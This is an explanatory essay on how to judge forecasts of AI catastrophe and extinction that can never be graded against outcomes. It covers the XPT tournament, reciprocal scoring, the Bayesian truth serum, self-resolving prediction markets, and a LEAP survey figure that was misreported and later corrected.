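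The analyst must assume that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. That is reasonable when an engineer answers seed questions about one kind of valve and a real question about another. For AI catastrophe, the choice of seed questions could largely determine the answer. In the XPT, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The next table averages these two figures using weights from different track records, calculated as simple ratios of accuracy instead of with Cooke's full formula.

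| Record used for the weights | Experts' weight relative to superforecasters' | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI questions, treated as independent | 65 to 1 | 3.0% |
| Four AI questions, treated as one | 2.5 to 1 | 2.3% |
| All 38 questions | 1 to 1 | 1.7% |
| Questions on which superforecasters did better, such as clean technology | 1 to 2.5 (assumed) | 1.1% |

The AI questions test whether people can foresee how fast AI will improve, but the two groups may disagree about extinction mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do.

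### From short-range accuracy to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between XPT participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that the short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly thought extinction likely, or mostly thought it unlikely, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

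A short test measures forecasting skill poorly, so this result doesn't rule out that skilled forecasters have special insight into extinction. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, people's accuracy in one survey correlated at only 0.26 with their accuracy in another when they answered in probabilities. Suppose the XPT scores are equally noisy and the real correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.26 = 0.15, which is right at the threshold for statistical significance with 169 people. The XPT result therefore makes a strong link unlikely but is consistent with a moderate one.

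Much larger records exist for ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as forecast, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This is good evidence that a group's probabilities can be well calibrated, at least when the group repeatedly forecasts similar events and learns the results.

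Nobody knows how well this accuracy carries over to less traditional questions. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how their success declines on other kinds, such as how one event would change the chances of another. The same is unknown for human forecasters, and questions about extinction are extremely unlike traditional ones.

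Waiting for more years of survival won't help much either. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of extinction is 1 in 200 each year and another thinks it is 1 in 20,000. The first gives humanity a 95.1% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the second gives it a 99.95% chance. If humanity does survive, the odds in favour of the second forecaster should rise by a factor of only 1.05, even though their annual estimates differ by a factor of 100.

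Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps and test the forecasts of each. Engineers did this for nuclear reactors in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a disastrous accident from the chances of smaller failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that the method is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure. Errors also multiply across steps. If a catastrophe requires four steps and a forecaster puts each at 20% when the right figure is 30%, the estimate will be 0.16% instead of 0.81%, about five times too low.

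The record is most useful for judging the speed of AI progress, which is one input to the risk estimates. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that speed, so it makes sense to give rapid progress more weight, though the effect on the overall risk is limited. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. With those figures, raising the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50% raises the overall risk from 4% to 6%, and even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%.

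Larger changes would have to come from revising the 10% and the 2% themselves, and no resolved question has tested either. The closest test in the next few years will be how often smaller AI disasters happen, such as the incident with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage that LEAP also asks about. If such incidents are much rarer or more common than forecasters expect at a given level of AI capability, that will be a reason to revise the estimate of the larger risk in the same direction. How far would still be a matter of judgement, because people might learn from many accidents that kill 50 how to prevent worse ones.

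## Scoring forecasters against one another

Nobody will be able to grade a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but researchers can compare it with other people's forecasts within days. Several methods pay forecasters based on that comparison. Forecasters receive the money long before any catastrophe in 2100, so the catastrophe can't make it worthless, as it would with bets and outcome-based scores. However, these methods reward agreement, and forecasters can agree on something false.

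### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of other capable forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a contest between two teams.

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster studies the question and submits a prediction of the other team's median forecast.
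3. The organisers calculate each team's median.
4. They pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between that person's number and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

Whether this scoring produces honest forecasts depends on what the forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. An *equilibrium* is a set of answers in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. There are three here, because they can all say 0, 100 million or 500 million.

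Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always works carefully and that Bob and Charlie know somebody will. They also assume that anyone who works carefully expects other careful people to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modelling too, because they can't win with any other number.

This argument would work just as well if 500 million were wrong. In the mathematical version, each forecaster sees the true value θ plus a personal error that is zero on average, so the errors mostly cancel in a large team's median. If the forecasters also share an error b, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed model, both teams' medians will be close to θ + b. The forecasters will collect nearly the full prize, and the forecast will be wrong by about b.

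A forecaster who disagrees with the others also has a reason to hide it. Someone who puts a risk at 10%, but expects the other team's median to be 2%, earns the most by answering 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that people have little reason to expect bias from a team with an excellent record. As for private information, such as an article in a language few people read, they argue that someone on the other team will probably find it too. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9^50, or 0.5%. But one person who finds it won't move the median much unless they persuade many of their teammates.

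### Tests on the weather, oil prices and COVID-19

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. The participants answered ten questions about 30 June, such as what the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India would be. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, they offered $100 to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In another, they offered it to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, they gave the five prizes by lottery.

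The table shows each group's median error compared with the control group's average, in standard deviations, so a more negative number means greater accuracy.

| Group | Participants | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
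| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than the lottery (p = 0.001). On the measure that used all five percentiles, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03) but still better than the lottery.

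The people scored against superforecasters don't seem to have known what the superforecasters would say. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, further from the superforecasters' 75,000 than the control group's 117,000. Most of them probably just tried to forecast the outcome, which is the method's aim.

But the experiment tested only part of the method. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants and the superforecasters weren't predicting each other. The researchers scored the superforecasters against real outcomes, and participants may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The participants had a stronger reason to be honest than they would with a panel no better than themselves. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

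A second study did use two teams that predicted each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19. The forecasters gave one estimate assuming no sudden change of policy and others assuming the government immediately adopted a particular policy, such as a mask mandate. There were 11 single policies and two bundles. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so these estimates couldn't be scored against outcomes.

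After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings for 2020. In their combined forecasts, the forecasters favoured a bundle of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they estimated would save over 40,000 lives that year. Parts of the ranking agreed with later research, including the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters also ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for it.

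The forecasts without a policy change could be checked against actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was near 280,000, a forecaster who predicted 379,000 deaths would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

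In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. A difference of that size matters little for ranking policies, but the survey can't show how much people's answers would differ from their beliefs on a more divisive subject.

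### Predicting other people's views on extinction

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed using the method for long-range questions, a practice they call *shadowing*. Whenever tournament organisers ask about something that won't resolve for years, they would also ask forecasters to predict the other team's answer. Forecasters would get feedback almost at once, and the organisers would get a provisional measure of skill.

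The XPT tried this later in 2022. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). A person could therefore report a high risk and still earn a reward for recognising that others thought it low. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, including these guesses about other people's forecasts.

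The people who best predicted others' views gave much lower estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100.

| Accuracy at predicting others | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Bottom fifth | 7% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science* suggests that the top fifth plausibly had the best understanding of their opponents' arguments, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But the same pattern could appear if people assume that others' views are similar to their own. Suppose the true median is 1%, and everyone guesses a figure halfway between their own estimate and that median. Someone who believes 0.5% will guess 0.75% and miss by 0.25 percentage points, while someone who believes 30% will guess 15.5% and miss by 14.5 points. The person with the higher estimate would score far worse regardless of who is right about extinction.

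The published account of the tournament gives some support to this explanation. Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and that their long-range forecasts were unusually extreme but their short-range ones were not. They suggest that people look harder for evidence on their own side when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them.

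The XPT participants' accuracy in predicting events had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it isn't a reason to trust the lower estimates, even if skill at predicting other people is.

The tournament also casts doubt on the assumption that careful people will reach the same answer. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If the organisers had asked for only one number and graded it against the other group's median, forecasters would have scored best by reporting that median instead of their own estimate.

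### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring method that can reward people for holding a minority view. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

For a respondent who chooses answer k, a common version of the score is

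ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who chose k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term, the *information score*, rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second, the *prediction score*, is highest when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

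Suppose 100 researchers say whether they put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 above 5%. Forty answer yes, and each predicts that 35% of the group will say yes. The other 60 answer no, and each predicts 20%.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Information score | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Prediction score | −0.01 | −0.10 |
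| Total | 0.46 | −0.31 |

"No" is the majority answer, but it scores worse because it is less common than the group predicted.

The people who answered no still had good reason to be honest, because they didn't know the result in advance. In Prelec's model, people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so the two groups make different predictions. A researcher whose honest answer is no expects 80% of people to say no and 20% to say yes. The geometric means of the predictions would then be about 77% for no and 22% for yes, making "no" surprisingly common and "yes" surprisingly rare. A researcher whose honest answer is yes expects the reverse, because they expect 35% of people to say yes, which would exceed a geometric mean of about 24%. Each of them therefore expects an honest answer to score higher.

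*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's theorem. Respondents must have a *common prior*, meaning they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The prior must treat respondents as interchangeable, and their private information must be independent once the true state of the world is fixed. The theorem also assumes infinitely many respondents. A large enough finite group also works, but *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the necessary size depends on the prior, which the organisers don't know.

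Several of these assumptions fit AI risk badly. Researchers who disagree about extinction often seem to start from different views of the world, not just different information. They also read the same papers, so their information isn't independent. And the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how opinions are split, as they may after reading the results of earlier surveys.

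Respondents can also earn rewards without being honest. If they all swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", their scores would be the same. Prelec's theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, so it is the best policy for someone who expects everyone else to be honest.

In most experiments, researchers have told participants only that honest answers will maximise their score, because the formula is hard to explain. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work the same way if no formula existed, as long as participants believed the claim. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the choice was hypothetical. People who heard the claim about honesty said 47%, close to the 44% that others gave when the donation was real.

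In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec also left out the claim and just showed people their scores after each question. Participants gradually stopped saying they recognised names the researchers had made up. This is better evidence for the formula itself, but recognising a name is much easier than judging whether a risk is above 5%.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

The truth serum collects answers separately, but forecasters often learn from one another. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market design for questions with no observable outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance were 5%, an average of 20 forecasters would take part.

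The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The organisers pay earlier forecasters for moving the probability towards it, except for the final few, who receive a flat fee because they might be able to influence the last forecaster too easily. If the last forecast is r, someone who changed the market's probability from a to q earns an amount proportional to

r ln(q/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

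Suppose the market stands at 10% and later closes at 4%. A forecaster who lowered it from 10% to 5% earns 0.024 units, and one who raised it to 15% loses 0.039. Someone who copies the previous forecast earns nothing.

The last forecast is a good substitute for the truth only if the earlier forecasts contain plenty of independent information. Srinivasan and colleagues assume this, and also that forecasters share a common prior and update perfectly on what they see. If twenty AI researchers have read the same mistaken paper, the last to forecast will probably repeat its mistake, however many forecasts came before. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that such markets may be poor at eliciting the chances of extreme outcomes.

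### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

Predictions of a group's judgement can be misreported even before anyone scores them. LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

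Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Yarrow compared it to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. Almost all of them will say yes if it has and no if it hasn't. A forecaster might therefore answer 100% if they think an eruption has a 51% chance, and 0% if they think it has a 49% chance.

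The blogger titotal worked out how far the numbers could differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is already well above the expert's own credence. The actual question was what share of panellists would choose "rapid". So suppose instead that 90% of them will choose it if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The best single prediction now depends on how the organisers score it.

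| Prediction of the share | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 16 points |
| 23% | 0.104 | 18 points |
| 36% | 0.087 | 25 points |
| 90% | 0.377 | 54 points |

Squared error, which LEAP used, penalises large misses heavily, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible shares, 36%. Absolute error counts every point of a miss equally, so the best answer is the median, 20%. Raising that answer by one point would help in the 23% of cases where the share is 90% and hurt in the other 77%. Under either rule, an expert who believes 23% gets the best expected score by giving a different number.

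Inferring an expert's credence from their prediction is just as uncertain. If an expert predicts that a share s of the panel will choose "rapid", and expects the share to be h if progress is rapid and l if it isn't, the expert's credence that progress is rapid is (s − l)/(h − l). The next table applies this formula to a prediction of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Expert's credence in rapid progress |
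|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

In the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right, the published 23% equals the expert's credence. These calculations also assume that respondents understood the question and worked out the best answer. Many probably didn't, and one participating forecaster admitted in the discussion of Yarrow's post that he had misread the question.

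By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its online announcement.

People involved in the survey still defended the format. A co-author of the report, writing in a personal capacity, replied to Yarrow that the institute can reward accurate predictions about the panel, and cited the research on reciprocal scoring. People can count the panel's votes even if they disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger gave the example of Bob, a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully predict what the rest of the panel will say. Karger also thought the problem did not greatly affect the report's main results, which rested on many other questions.

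These are good reasons to ask about the panel's verdict, but they don't justify reading the answers as credences. In the reciprocal scoring experiments, people predicted other people's forecasts of an unknown outcome. The volcano example applies to LEAP's respondents because they were predicting votes the panellists will cast after seeing the outcome.

A survey can avoid the confusion by asking separately for the probability that progress will be rapid and the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. A proper scoring rule can grade the second answer in 2030, and comparing the two answers would show how much each respondent trusts the panel. LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence is close to the second kind, since it concerns whether most panellists will agree that such a system exists.

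### When agreement tracks the truth

The strongest evidence for scoring people against each other comes from questions whose answers researchers could also check. Besides the 2021 experiment, Lehmann describes a study by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. The study used *proxy scoring*, which grades each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts. Forecasts were more accurate with proxy scoring than when forecasters were unpaid, and about as accurate as with Brier scoring. This is encouraging for questions about rare disasters, whose outcomes take so long to observe.

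Proxy scores can also help identify skilled forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 resolved questions to separate skill from luck, and suggests proxy scoring as a faster alternative. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scored AI models by comparing each model's forecasts with an average of the other models' forecasts, adjusted to be more extreme. These scores correlated strongly with scores based on real outcomes.

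Other evidence is less favourable. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews, people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them for matching each other's reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and were less honest than people who received a fixed fee. The game made collusion unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort, so a fixed fee might not have the same advantage in a difficult forecasting task. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this whole family of methods is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

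For AI, shared error is a bigger worry than collusion. The XPT's superforecasters gave a probability of only 2.3% to what happened with AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. Scored against the outcome, a forecaster who agreed with them would get a Brier score of 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who said 50%, since lower is better. If the two were scored against the superforecasters' 2.3% instead, their squared errors would be 0 and 0.23, and the forecaster who agreed would win the prize. The experts would have been only a slightly better reference group, since they gave 8.6%.

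Agreement is therefore a good substitute for truth only when forecasters' mistakes are mostly independent, because forecasters who misjudge the same trend can agree and still be wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock anticipated this in their 2022 proposal, where they called such measures a "silver standard" and wanted researchers to trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. A tournament could test this on every AI question that resolves within a year or two by scoring forecasts against both the outcome and the other team's forecasts. If the two methods often produce different winners, the organisers shouldn't use agreement to decide whose forecasts of extinction to trust.
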